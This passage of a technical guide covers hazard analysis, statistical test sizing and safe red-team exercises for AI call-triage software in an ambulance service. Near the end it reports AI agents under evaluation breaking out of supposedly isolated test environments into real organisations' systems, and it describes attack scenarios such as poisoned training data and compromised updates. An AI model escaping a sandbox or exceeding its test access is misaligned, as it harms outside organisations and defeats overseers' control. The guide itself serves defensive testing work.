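| Missing: no red warning while the caller describes a life-threatening condition (long wait) | The software mishears an accent | Play recorded and re-enacted calls from every accent group in the region | In each group, the software misses no larger a share than unaided call-takers miss on the same calls |
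| Wrong, too low: "routine" for a life-threatening condition (long wait) | The caller is calm, and the software treats a calm voice as reassuring | Give calls from nurses and composed bystanders to some call-takers with the software and to others without it | Call-takers with the software under-triage no more of these calls than those without it |
| Wrong, too high: a red warning for a minor injury at a busy time (no crew free) | The software picks up a television or a shouting crowd | Add background noise, at levels measured on real calls, to calls about minor problems | Red warnings on at most 3% of these calls |
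| Late: a red warning more than 10 seconds after the caller describes the key sign (long wait) | Overload slows the software | Replay calls at 1.5 times the busiest hour on record | At least 99% of warnings arrive within 10 seconds |
| Withdrawn too soon: the warning disappears before the call-taker responds (long wait) | The data link drops and the software forgets the start of the call | Cut the link at 200 different moments in scripted calls | The warning stays until the call-taker dismisses it, every time, and the screen reports the lost link within 5 seconds |

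*TRIDENT* (2025), a design for handling emergency calls in Caribbean-accented English, notes that trained professionals, repeat callers and composed bystanders often report critical emergencies without sounding stressed. In that design, a distressed voice can raise a call's priority, but tone of voice does not override what the caller reports.

STPA shows that a time limit is needed, but engineers have to set the number. In Leveson and Thomas's aircraft braking example, the automatic brakes must act within "TBD seconds" of touchdown. For the late warning, engineers can work out the limit from the 90 seconds in the hazard. Suppose a caller needs 30 seconds to describe the key sign, the call-taker needs 20 to check it, and the dispatcher needs 30 to assign an ambulance. That leaves 10 seconds for the software.

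The limit on false warnings depends on the number of spare ambulances. Suppose the region has ten in its busiest hour, takes 200 calls about minor problems in that hour, and loses an ambulance for an hour on each needless run. If call-takers accepted every false warning, a 5% false-warning rate would use all ten spare ambulances on average. A 3% rate would use six on average, but about 4% of such hours would still have more than ten false warnings. The ambulance service, not the software supplier alone, should decide whether that is acceptable.

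The lost-link test must succeed every time because ordinary program code keeps the warning on the screen, and a programmer can state exactly what that code must do. Abdulkhaleq developed a way to translate STPA results into formal rules and automatically generate software tests from them, which suits such requirements. The accent test allows some misses because speech recognition is statistical. Its limit is therefore a rate, and the test needs enough calls in each group to measure it.

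Some tests will lead to changes in the design or procedures. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses STPA to derive timing limits, confirmation steps and interface changes, and recommends wording them in testable terms. In the call centre, the red warning might require a keypress before the call-taker can close the call. The tester would then check that the keypress works and that staff read the warning before pressing the key.

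### When failure mode analysis is enough

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the components instead. As *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* describes it, the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and works up to the consequences. This is a good way to examine headsets, servers, power supplies and phone lines, which fail in familiar ways.

FMEA is less effective at finding accidents that happen when every component works as specified. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced a false signal when they unfolded. The software treated this as touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The signal was normal for the legs, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. In a 2025 master's thesis listed by MIT, Wataru Suzuki applied STPA to the semi-automatic trains planned for Japan's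 Tokaido Shinkansen line. In one scenario, the train departs while a passenger is standing undetected between it and the platform doors, even though no component has failed.

Slides from INCOSE, a systems engineering organisation, separate reliability from safety in the same way. Call-handling software that crashes twice a day is unreliable, but it may do little harm if it clearly reports each crash and staff can manage without it. Software that never crashes but rates calls as routine because the caller sounds calm is reliable but dangerous. Analysts would probably find the crashes with FMEA, but they are more likely to find the rating error with STPA.

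It is hard to say how much more STPA finds than older methods. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost, but they developed and teach the method. Hong and colleagues call STPA labour-intensive and say it needs experts that software teams often lack. The STPA in *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a study of one type of radiotherapy, involved four medical physicists as analysts and a hospital team with a core of four other people. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* notes that the healthcare version of FMEA, one of the older methods, also takes a significant investment of time and staff.

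FMEA alone is enough if a fault is confined to a component whose failures are well understood and immediately obvious to staff. If the software interprets its input, or a person acts on its output, the plan needs STPA or an equivalent method. Most services will want to use both, with FMEA covering the equipment room and STPA the dispatch desk.

### Operating conditions, baseline, ranking and fallback

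The plan should state the operating conditions precisely enough for a call-taker to tell whether a call falls within them. For the call software, these conditions are the languages, types of phone line, noise levels, maximum call load, kinds of emergency and software version. For example, the plan should use wording like "English-language medical calls, at up to 300 calls an hour" rather than "normal conditions". Each condition needs either a test or a rule that sends the call to the fallback. The operating conditions can exclude Polish, but the plan then has to specify how the service will answer callers who speak only Polish.

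The software and the baseline, which is the present service, have to be tested on the same calls. The region's 4% miss rate comes from live work, so it cannot be compared directly with the software's rate on a test set full of difficult calls. Call-takers working without the software should rate that set too. The tester can also use the set to compare the software with a simpler alternative, such as a rule that flags phrases like "not breathing".

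Testers also have to decide the right answer for each test call. *DispatchMAS* cites studies in which language models agreed moderately to strongly with paramedics' triage decisions, but a model can agree with paramedics by repeating their mistakes. The patient's eventual diagnosis is also an imperfect guide, because chest pain that turns out to be indigestion may still have warranted an ambulance given what the caller said. A sensible compromise is to have a panel of clinicians listen to the call, rate it without seeing the software's rating, and then use hospital records to look for signs they missed. Even this may not work at the sifting stage, for which *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* found nothing close to a conventional ground truth. Testers might have to judge a tool for that stage by whether dispatchers find the right calls sooner.

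Few services can test everything at once, so they need to rank hazards. The usual method is to multiply severity by likelihood. Leveson and Thomas object that nobody can know the likelihood before the design exists, or even afterwards if the system relies heavily on software, and that real projects have wrongly dismissed plausible hazards as "marginal".

Exposure is easier to estimate because it is the number of times a week that the dangerous context arises, whether or not the software fails. Call records can supply this number. Suppose that 100 of the region's 1,000 life-threatening calls a week come from people with strong regional or foreign accents, and that the data link fails for an hour every three months, affecting about six life-threatening calls each time, or one every two weeks. A software failure in either context could end in a death, so the two hazards are equally severe. The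 accent tests therefore come first and get more test calls, because exposure is higher. The link test comes later but stays in the plan, because low exposure does not justify leaving a potentially fatal hazard untested.

The fallback needs its own specification, covering what triggers it, how staff find out, what they do, how many are needed, and who decides to go back to the software. In the call centre, a lost link or a poor transcription would trigger it, and call-takers would work from printed question cards. If calls then take 20% longer, a shift that normally needs ten people needs twelve. A pass might require every call-taker to be using the cards within a minute and under-triage to stay at or below the unaided rate.

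The specification should also list everything the fallback depends on, because a common-cause failure can disable both the fallback and the software. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose system for clearing battery smoke failed because the battery fault also shut down the unit that powered the system. Similarly, question cards stored on the same server as the call software would be unavailable if that server failed.

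### How a plan goes wrong

A plan can set an accuracy target that has nothing to do with any hazard. For example, only 5% of the region's calls are life-threatening, so software that never showed a red warning would still meet a target of 95% accuracy. To avoid this, the tester can trace each target back through an unsafe control action to a hazard, and drop any target that can't be traced to one.

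Part of the work by Hagiwara and colleagues shows how easily the link between a possible harm and its test can weaken. They found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios, including clinicians not properly checking the software's diagnosis. They then measured how far different methods of explaining the model agreed with each other on 40 skin images. Poor agreement may well be a useful sign that a case needs a second look. But no clinicians took part, so the experiment cannot show whether this sign would make them check more carefully. The user study is still to come.

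Test plans also leave out groups of users, often because recordings of their calls are hard to get. Suppose that 90% of life-threatening calls come from people whose accents the software handles well, and that it misses 2% of those calls and 20% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 3.8%, which is lower than the call-takers' 4% despite the 20% rate for the second group. An average can also hide high miss rates for children, people who use text relay because they are deaf, and people calling on behalf of a stranger. Comparing the test set with the stakeholder list from the first step of STPA is a good way to find missing groups.

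The third problem is changing a limit after seeing the results. If the software misses 5% of calls in a group where call-takers miss 4%, someone will suggest that the two are comparable, or that a few of the recordings were inaudible and should not count. Either may be true. To guard against this, the team should write down the limits and the rules for excluding calls, and have someone outside the development team sign and date them before the test is run. If a limit turns out to be wrong, for instance because dispatchers need 40 seconds instead of 30, the team should derive a new one from the hazard, record why it changed, and test again on calls that the developers have not seen.

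## How much test evidence is enough

A pass criterion for a statistical model is usually a rate, which determines how many cases the test needs. The EU AI Act sets no such rate, and Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find that neither NIST's framework nor the Council of Europe's AI convention sets one. They propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it covers, and that engineers then test against it. Until then, services and suppliers have to choose the rate themselves.

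Suppose the call software shows a red warning only for cardiac arrest, and the supplier claims that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If cardiac arrests make up 1% of calls, the region's 20,000 calls a week include 200 of them.

### A test with no misses

If the software misses a share p of cardiac arrests and the test calls are independent, the chance of no misses in n cardiac arrests is (1 − p)^n. This chance should be small when p is too high, so that a bad system rarely passes by luck. Setting it to 5% gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p for small p. A test of n cardiac arrests with no misses therefore supports a claim that the miss rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the test needs 2,995 cardiac arrests without a miss, using the exact formula.

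Only true emergencies count towards the total of 2,995, because other calls contain no emergency for the software to miss. If they make up 1% of calls, collecting that many takes about 300,000 calls, or 15 weeks of the region's work. Reviewers who listen only to calls with a red warning will never find the emergencies the software missed, so they also need ambulance and hospital records.

A 95% confidence level means that a system right at the limit would pass one test in twenty. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the system is good enough. If a developer keeps retesting until a run comes out clean, a system at the limit has a 40% chance of passing within ten separate tests. The plan should therefore fix the number of attempts as well as the number of calls.

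A good system can also easily fail a zero-miss test. Software that misses 1 in 2,000 cardiac arrests, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of detecting all 2,995 in the test. Allowing one miss raises the number of cases needed to about 4,740, and allowing two raises it to about 6,300.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible failure rates. A clean run on a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts reduces the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14. The same run reduces the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3, which is almost no evidence. By this measure, 2,995 cardiac arrests with none missed reduce the odds that the software misses 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by a factor of about 4.5.

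A more modest claim needs a much smaller test. If call-takers miss 4% of cardiac arrests, the supplier might claim only that the software misses fewer. A test of 500 cardiac arrests with at most 12 misses would support that claim at 95% confidence, and software with a true miss rate of 2% would pass about four times in five. These figures assume the 4% is exact, and the test needs more calls if the tester has to estimate it too.

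### When test calls resemble each other

Calls from one centre, or calls read by one actor, tend to be alike. Software that handles one of them will probably handle the others, so each extra call adds less evidence than a call picked at random. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of calls in each cluster and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results within a cluster are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different clusters and 1 if they are identical.

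Suppose the test uses 20 cardiac arrests from each call-taker, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the test needs nearly twice as many cases. The last column of the table includes this correction.

| Miss rate to rule out | Cardiac arrests without a miss, if independent | With a design effect of 1.95 | Weeks of the region's calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 74 | 145 | Under 1 |
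| 1% | 299 | 584 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,841 | 29 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 58,415 | 292 |

Testers cannot estimate ρ from a clean test, because there are no misses to compare. They can estimate it from an earlier version that did miss some calls, or repeat the calculation with several plausible values. They should be most suspicious of artificial copies. If a supplier adds 20 kinds of background noise to each of 150 recordings, it has 3,000 test calls, but with ρ near 1 they provide little more evidence than the original 150. A clean result would then support a claim that the miss rate is below about 2%, not 0.1%.

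If the plan sets a limit for each accent group, each group needs its own full set of cases. Ten groups, each with a 1% limit, need 2,990 cardiac arrest cases in total, even before any correction for clustering.

### Counting false alarms

Suppose the software detects 90% of cardiac arrests (its sensitivity) and correctly raises no alert on 95% of other calls (its specificity). If 1,000 of 100,000 calls are cardiac arrests, it raises an alert for 900 of them. It also raises false alerts on 5% of the other 99,000 calls, which is 4,950. Of the 5,850 alerts in total, fewer than one in six is correct.

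Better sensitivity hardly changes this. At 99% sensitivity, there would be 990 true alerts but still 4,950 false ones. Raising specificity to 99% instead would reduce the false alerts to 990, and almost half of all alerts would be true.

A supplier's test set can hide the problem. If half of its calls are cardiac arrests, about 95% of the same software's warnings will be correct. Such a set is good for measuring sensitivity because it contains many emergencies, but the buyer has to recalculate the false alerts using the local share of emergencies. In the region, that means about 990 false alerts a week alongside 180 true ones, and the dispatch desk has to be able to handle them.

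### The limits of testing alone

Some transport systems need failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of an urban train processor whose chance of failing in an hour must be below 10⁻¹². For critical aircraft systems, the usual figure is 10⁻⁹. They show that a tester who starts with no opinion of a program and sees it run for a given time without failing should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. The tester would therefore have to watch a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to give the program an even chance of completing another billion.

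Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

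Very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing, even when faults are fixed as they are found, because the common faults show up early and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the average time between failures at that point, and by the 130th it was 70 times. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises its difficulty in demonstrating very high reliability.

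Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so showing that driverless cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. These distances are so long because deaths are rare. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the formula requires only about 4 million miles without one.

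Testers can replay recorded calls much faster than real time, which gives call software an advantage over cars and aircraft controls. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.3 years of testing could show that a system with only one input a day meets even the one-in-a-billion standard, if each test took a tenth of a second. But they add that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. A computer could process 300,000 calls in days, while clinicians might need months to agree on the right answers.

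### What can be added

Simulation lets testers cover situations that rarely occur, such as a call from a collapsing building. According to GlobalSpec, a trade publication, the RAND report suggests several additions to road testing, including simulators and scenario tests. Testers who rely on simulation assume that software that would fail on a real case will also fail on the simulated one. With re-enacted calls, this depends on whether the actors sound enough like frightened people. Testers can check this by re-enacting some real calls and comparing the software's results on both versions.

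Levy and Perl recommend RoMA, a tool that makes many small random changes to one input and records the model's confidence in its strongest wrong answer each time. It fits a normal curve to these scores to estimate how often the wrong answer would win. This can give an estimate even when no failure occurs in the sample, but it assumes that the scores follow the curve, which Levy and Perl acknowledge is not always true, for example when language models read text with typing errors. The version that covers a whole category of inputs also changes only inputs that the model originally got right. For the call software, it would measure how stable the correct ratings are and leave out the cardiac arrests that the software misses outright.

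Prior evidence can replace part of a local test. Suppose the same version of the software has already handled 1,000 cardiac arrests in another region without a miss. If the tester counts these in full, the local test needs 1,995 more cases. At half weight, it needs 2,495. To choose a weight, the tester has to assume how similar the regions are, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no convincing measure of similarity for software. They are just as cautious about a developer's record. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees ten successes in ten projects can justify only a 92% expectation that the next will succeed.

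A service can collect its own evidence in shadow mode, running the software on live calls without acting on its output. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a way to update failure estimates from such data separately for each operating situation, so a shortage of noisy calls is visible even when there are many quiet ones. Relying on shadow data means assuming that calls will stay much the same after launch. The data also cannot show how call-takers will behave once they see the warnings.

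Redundancy means adding a second safeguard that can catch what the first one misses. If the software and the call-taker each miss 4% of cardiac arrests, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same one only 0.16% of the time. But some calls are hard for both. Suppose each misses 1% of the easy calls, which make up 90% of the total, and 31% of the hard ones. Each still misses 4% overall, but together they miss almost 1%, six times the first estimate. Littlewood and Strigini use this reasoning to explain why even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Testing the software and the call-taker together is therefore safer than multiplying their separate miss rates, and 299 cardiac arrests with no joint miss are enough to rule out a combined miss rate of 1% with 95% confidence.

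Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives an example of redundancy over time. An aircraft's camera looks for "no entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and the system may miss no more than 2 signs in 10,000. It takes 12 images of each sign and needs to recognise the sign in six of them. Pai calculates that the model can miss the sign in 10% of individual images and still meet the target with some margin. Checking this to the precision he chose takes 26,393 independent, representative samples. The calculation assumes that misses in different images of the same sign are independent. If every miss were instead caused by fog that hid a sign in all 12 images, the system would miss 10% of signs, 500 times the target.

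Restricting how software is used reduces what the evidence has to cover. If emergency-call software is allowed to raise a call's priority but never lower it, a cardiac arrest that the software misses should still get the call-taker's own rating. The service might then not need to show a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for the software alone. This assumes that call-takers do not become less careful when no warning appears, which needs a separate test.

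A rule that limits the software to tested conditions depends on reliably recognising calls that fall outside them. If 5% of the region's calls fall outside those conditions, and the software wrongly accepts one in ten of these calls, it will rate 100 calls a week with no evidence that it can do so safely.

### Red-team findings and failure rates

A red team's success rate does not measure how often a system will fail in service, and it is hard to compare even with another team's rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rate depends on which attacks the team makes, under what conditions, and who or what judges the results. It also depends on what counts as one attack. If a trick works on 1% of independent tries, and the team counts 100 tries as one attack that succeeds if any of them works, it will report a success rate of about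 63%.

The method used to judge whether an output is harmful can affect test results as much as the attack does. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight such methods on the same outputs from two models. The choice of method changed the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model seemed more robust. The experiment used English prompts from a single dataset, so it shows that the problem exists but not how large it is elsewhere.

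A failure that the team can reproduce proves that the system can fail in that way. Kaur points out that no number of clean runs can rule such a failure out. To estimate how often it will happen in service, the team needs to know how common the triggering situation is and to test the system on a fresh random sample of such situations.

Suppose a red team finds that the software misses cardiac arrests in 8 of 10 calls made through a translation app. The tester then draws 50 such calls at random from the records and finds 15 misses, or 30%. If 2% of all cardiac arrests are reported this way, this weakness causes 6 misses per 1,000 cardiac arrests, six times the supplier's limit for all causes. If only 1 in 10,000 is reported this way, the weakness causes 3 misses per 100,000. This method doesn't work for deliberate attacks, because the attacker decides how often the situation arises.

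A red team's failure to break a system is stronger evidence of safety if the team would have broken a worse one. In an illustration by Kaur, a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If that team fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the team instead breaks 85% of safe systems, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. A service can roughly gauge its red team's ability by planting known faults in a copy of the software and counting how many the team finds.

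### When old evidence stops applying

Test results describe one version of the software in one environment. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. A trained model's environment can change while the software stays the same, which is called distribution shift. In the earlier accent example, the software misses 2% of life-threatening calls in one group and 20% in the other. If the second group grows from 10% to 25% of these calls, the overall miss rate rises from 3.8% to 6.5%. A tester who has results for each group can recalculate the overall miss rate as the mix changes. A group that was absent from the test, or a new telephone system that alters the sound of every call, requires new tests.

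*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking, while the system runs, whether incoming data differs from the training data. The method uses this comparison to assign a level of confidence to the model's output, which it then feeds into a wider model of the system's safety. This could warn a call centre of a problem long before it had collected enough missed cases to notice a trend. But the software can get familiar inputs wrong and unusual ones right, so the centre still has to check a sample of calls against what happened to the patients.

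An update weakens existing test evidence because the tests were run on the previous version. Littlewood and Strigini note that most models of improving software assume that every fix works, although a fix can introduce a fault worse than the old one. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time after even minor changes in wording or format. A supplier that rewrites the instructions it gives to a language model should therefore treat the change as an update.

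Replaying the stored calls on each new version takes little effort once clinicians have agreed on the answers. But developers who see which calls the software missed will adjust it to pass them, and the set gradually stops being a fair sample. An independent tester should keep a set of calls that the developers never see, tell them only whether the software passed, and regularly add recent calls. The contract should also require the supplier to announce every update in advance, so that the service knows when to test again.

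## Running a red-team exercise safely

Red-teaming looks for failures that a sample of test calls misses. *AI Red Teaming*, by CISA officials Spring and Bawa, describes it as one part of testing AI, which is itself one part of testing software. They argue that AI's potential to injure people or behave unpredictably doesn't call for a drastically different approach, since ordinary software can do both. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine caused several deaths because its software could carry out operations in the wrong order, a type of flaw that is often hard to reproduce.

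An ambulance service that follows this view records red-team findings in the same fault list as its other test results, and the same person decides what to do about both. If the AI exercise is run separately and has its own report, that person may not see the report until after the release decision.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) sets out 15 steps, from deciding to form a team to retesting after fixes. It covers systems built on language models, but most of the steps also suit a model that analyses traffic camera footage or forecasts floods. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that definitions centred on prompts leave out models like these, which also have to work under stress.

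### Setting the question and scope

The team needs a question that its findings can answer, such as "Can a caller with a life-threatening condition end up with a 'routine' rating that the call-taker accepts?" From this question, testers can work out what to look for and who has to take part. If the question were only "Is the call software safe?", they would not know where to start or when to stop.

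The scope should also specify whether the testers will play attackers. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, and found that people use "adversarial" both for malicious behaviour and for any test under extreme conditions. An emergency service needs both kinds of test. If the contract mentions only attackers, testers may not check how the system handles frightened callers.

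When the scope is very broad, testers may examine only a narrow range of harms. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes testers with limited time who kept returning to one type of harm because it was easy to trigger. But detailed instructions can steer testers away from problems that nobody expected. A reasonable compromise is to spend most of the time on hazards already on the list and keep a few days free for the testers' own ideas.

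The team then chooses whether to test the model alone or the whole product. Testing the model alone is cheaper and can start before the screens exist, but it doesn't show whether the product is safe. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that parts which are safe separately can be vulnerable together, and that good controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. Microsoft's red team also imitates real attacks on complete systems (*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025). For the call software, the complete system includes the phone line, the screen and the call-taker.

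### Choosing the testers

In-house testers know the system, can start early and are easy to call back, but they work for the organisation that wants to release it. Feffer and colleagues note that such a team may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it often have no power to block one.

Sources differ on how independent red-teamers must be. Spring and Bawa define AI red-teaming as evaluation by a third party, so an in-house exercise would not count. The Japan AI Safety Institute accepts in-house teams if the people who plan and run the attacks are independent of the manager responsible for the product. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires large financial firms that have to undergo simulated attacks to hire outside testers for every third test, and it counts a mixed team as in-house. The rule doesn't apply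 to ambulance services, but they could adapt it by having outsiders lead the last exercise before release.

Security specialists and AI specialists tend to find different weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues compare 69 papers on security red teams with 99 on AI red teams. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the surrounding system for weaknesses first. The call centre needs both kinds of specialist, because an attacker will use the easiest way in.

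Neither group can judge which wrong rating would lead to a death. For healthcare, the Japan AI Safety Institute suggests including doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lawyers who know medical law. The call centre exercise would need a paramedic and a call-taker from the current rota, as well as people whom the software may serve badly, such as callers with speech impairments.

Members of the public need enough time to be useful testers. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, volunteers and paid crowds had 30 to 50 minutes per task and mostly found problems that were quick to find, while two other exercises lasted six or seven months. None of the exercises gave members of the public both open-ended instructions and plenty of time. A call centre could try this cheaply by paying six people for a week each.

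Testers may spend days acting out the death of a child or listening to recordings of real cases. Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting testers' exposure to distressing material and offering them support afterwards. The service should budget for this support.

### Deciding what testers can see and touch

Testers with no inside knowledge most closely resemble an outside attacker, but they spend much of their time learning what the supplier could have told them. Testers who have the design documents can examine more of the system in the same time. Buyers of a commercial model may not have this choice, because they can usually test it only from outside, with limited logs.

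Testers should have only the access their scenario requires. Someone playing a caller needs only a phone, while someone testing misuse by staff needs a call-taker's login. The service should create separate accounts for the exercise, record everything testers do with them, and close them on the last day.

Testers who get stuck can waste the rest of the exercise. The financial rules allow the organisers to give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the next stage. For example, if the call centre's testers cannot get into the map server after three days, the organisers could give them a copy of the server and see whether dispatchers notice an altered address. The report must mention this help, because the result does not show that an outsider could get that far.

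The team also has to agree how far to go in proving a weakness. The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes between showing that an attack is possible, giving evidence that it would probably work, and carrying it out. For anything connected to live equipment, evidence that the attack would probably work is usually enough.

A written agreement, which security specialists call rules of engagement, should record the scope, the limits and the legal protection for testers. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends adding confidentiality, a ban on subcontracting and a clause on who pays for damage. Sinha and colleagues warn that the terms of leading AI providers often give no protection to well-meaning researchers, so a service whose software runs on another company's model should also get that company's written consent.

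### Building scenarios from the hazard list

Each scenario starts from an unsafe control action in the hazard analysis, such as a "routine" rating for a patient who has stopped breathing. The team then asks who or what could cause it. The table lists five kinds of cause.

| Kind of test | What the team varies | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading input | Calls or address entries that give a false picture of the emergency | A false call takes the last free ambulance, or a real one gets "routine" |
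| Corrupted data | Errors planted in copies of the map, the call records or the training data | The error reaches the dispatcher and nobody notices |
| Compromised supplier | An update or outside component that differs from the approved version | The service installs it unchecked, or cannot return to the old version |
| Misuse by staff | Shortcuts under pressure, and deliberate abuse of a login | One person can change the warning threshold without leaving a trace |
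| Users in distress | Callers who cry, whisper, drop the phone or tell the story out of order | The software rates the case too low and the call-taker accepts it |

Outside teams may have little practice with some of these. Majumdar and colleagues note that most AI experts overlook risks from insiders. Feffer and colleagues classified 104 research papers and found that 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech. A team that has spent years getting chatbots to say offensive things may need the paramedic's help to think of testing a caller who leaves out a crucial fact.

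When simulating users in distress, it helps to invent specific people, as the Japan AI Safety Institute suggests. An actor told only to play "a confused caller" has few details to use. Testers can draw several tests from a man who speaks limited English, whose wife has collapsed and whose toddler is screaming beside the phone.

Automated tools can then produce thousands of variations on a scenario, with different voices, noise levels and orders of events, and rerun them after every update. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* finds them useful for clearly defined exercises, but they can't decide which kinds of failure to look for. People also need to judge the results, because a tool that counts missing red warnings won't detect that a call-taker looked at a warning and misunderstood it. At one public event, judges worked all weekend to evaluate each report by hand. It therefore makes sense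 for people to find the first example, software to explore variations, and people to judge a sample of the results, including some that the tool marked as harmless.

### Keeping the exercise away from real patients and passengers

Testing on the live service is most realistic, but it can slow the service down or set off its defences. If the software learns from its users, test inputs may also make it worse, so the team must know beforehand how to restore it. Testing on a separate copy avoids these dangers, although the Japan AI Safety Institute warns that results may differ from those in the live service.

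To make tests realistic, the European Commission's rules for the financial sector have testers attack live systems in secret for at least 12 weeks. Staff who know about a test are more alert than usual. The rules acknowledge that these attacks can crash systems or destroy data. Emergency services should start with a replica, because a delay in reaching a patient cannot be undone the way a wrong bank payment often can. They should use the live service only for what cannot be tested on the replica. The shift supervisor has to know about any live test, even if the call-takers don't.

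A replica of the call centre needs its own phone numbers, screens and map, and must have no connection to real ambulances. Its patient records should be invented, because Majumdar and colleagues note that methods for identifying people in supposedly anonymous data keep improving. Invented records tend to be too tidy, so someone should add misspelled names, missing ages and duplicate addresses. Every invented address should also carry a mark that dispatchers recognise, in case a test call reaches real dispatchers.

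Similar arrangements protect other services. A hospital can run past cases through a diagnostic tool on a system that no treating clinician can see. A bus operator can test on a closed track, with no passengers and a brake that works independently of the software under test. Engineers can test a monitoring tool for a live signalling network by feeding it a one-way copy of the network's data, so that nothing the testers do reaches the network.

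A test environment described as isolated may still give AI agents access to real systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the real systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, 2026).

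An engineer outside the red team should check that the replica is isolated before the exercise and after every change to the set-up. The replica should block all outgoing connections except those on a short list, and it should hold no passwords that work anywhere else. A separate system should monitor its traffic, since software that escapes might also disable a monitor inside the replica. These precautions matter most if the software under test, or an automated testing tool, can act on its own.

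The team must agree in advance when to stop. For the call centre, sensible stop rules are:

- a test call reaches a real dispatcher, or any test traffic leaves the replica
- the real centre takes longer than its normal limit to answer calls
- a major incident begins, or a genuine attack seems to be under way
- a tester or call-taker becomes distressed and wants to stop

One named person needs the authority to halt the exercise without asking anyone, and a deputy has to cover their absences. The financial rules give a similar role to the leader of a small control team with access to the board. In the call centre, the duty manager could have this authority, but not the project manager, because they have a release date to meet. Anyone taking part may call for a stop, and participants use an agreed phrase to signal that an emergency is real. The team should rehearse the halt and time it. The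 region receives about 120 calls an hour, so if a live test takes four minutes to shut down, about eight people will call during that time.

### Recording and grading findings

A finding is useful only if someone who was not at the exercise can reproduce it and knows who must act on it. The table shows an invented finding for the call software.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Software version 4.2, on the replica, with a clear line. A caller says that her father has stopped breathing, then hands the phone to a neighbour, who calmly asks when help will come. The suggested level drops from "immediate" to "routine". |
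| Repeatability | 14 of 20 runs with different actors; none of 20 when the first caller stays on the line |
| Severity | Critical. Call-takers accepted "routine" in 5 of the 14 failed runs, which would have delayed the ambulance. |
| Safeguard that failed | The red warning stays until the call-taker dismisses it. They had already done so, and nothing stops the software from lowering its suggestion afterwards. |
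| Owner | The supplier's head of engineering, for the repair within 14 days; the centre's clinical lead, for a temporary rule from today that call-takers ask about breathing again before lowering a level |
| Exposure | The phone changes hands in 12 of 400 life-threatening calls sampled from the records, or about 30 a week in the region |

The comparison runs under "repeatability" show that changing the speaker affects the result, so the developer knows where to look. If the team cannot repeat a failure, it should keep the finding open, along with the recordings and logs, because the fault may depend on timing, as one did in the Therac-25.

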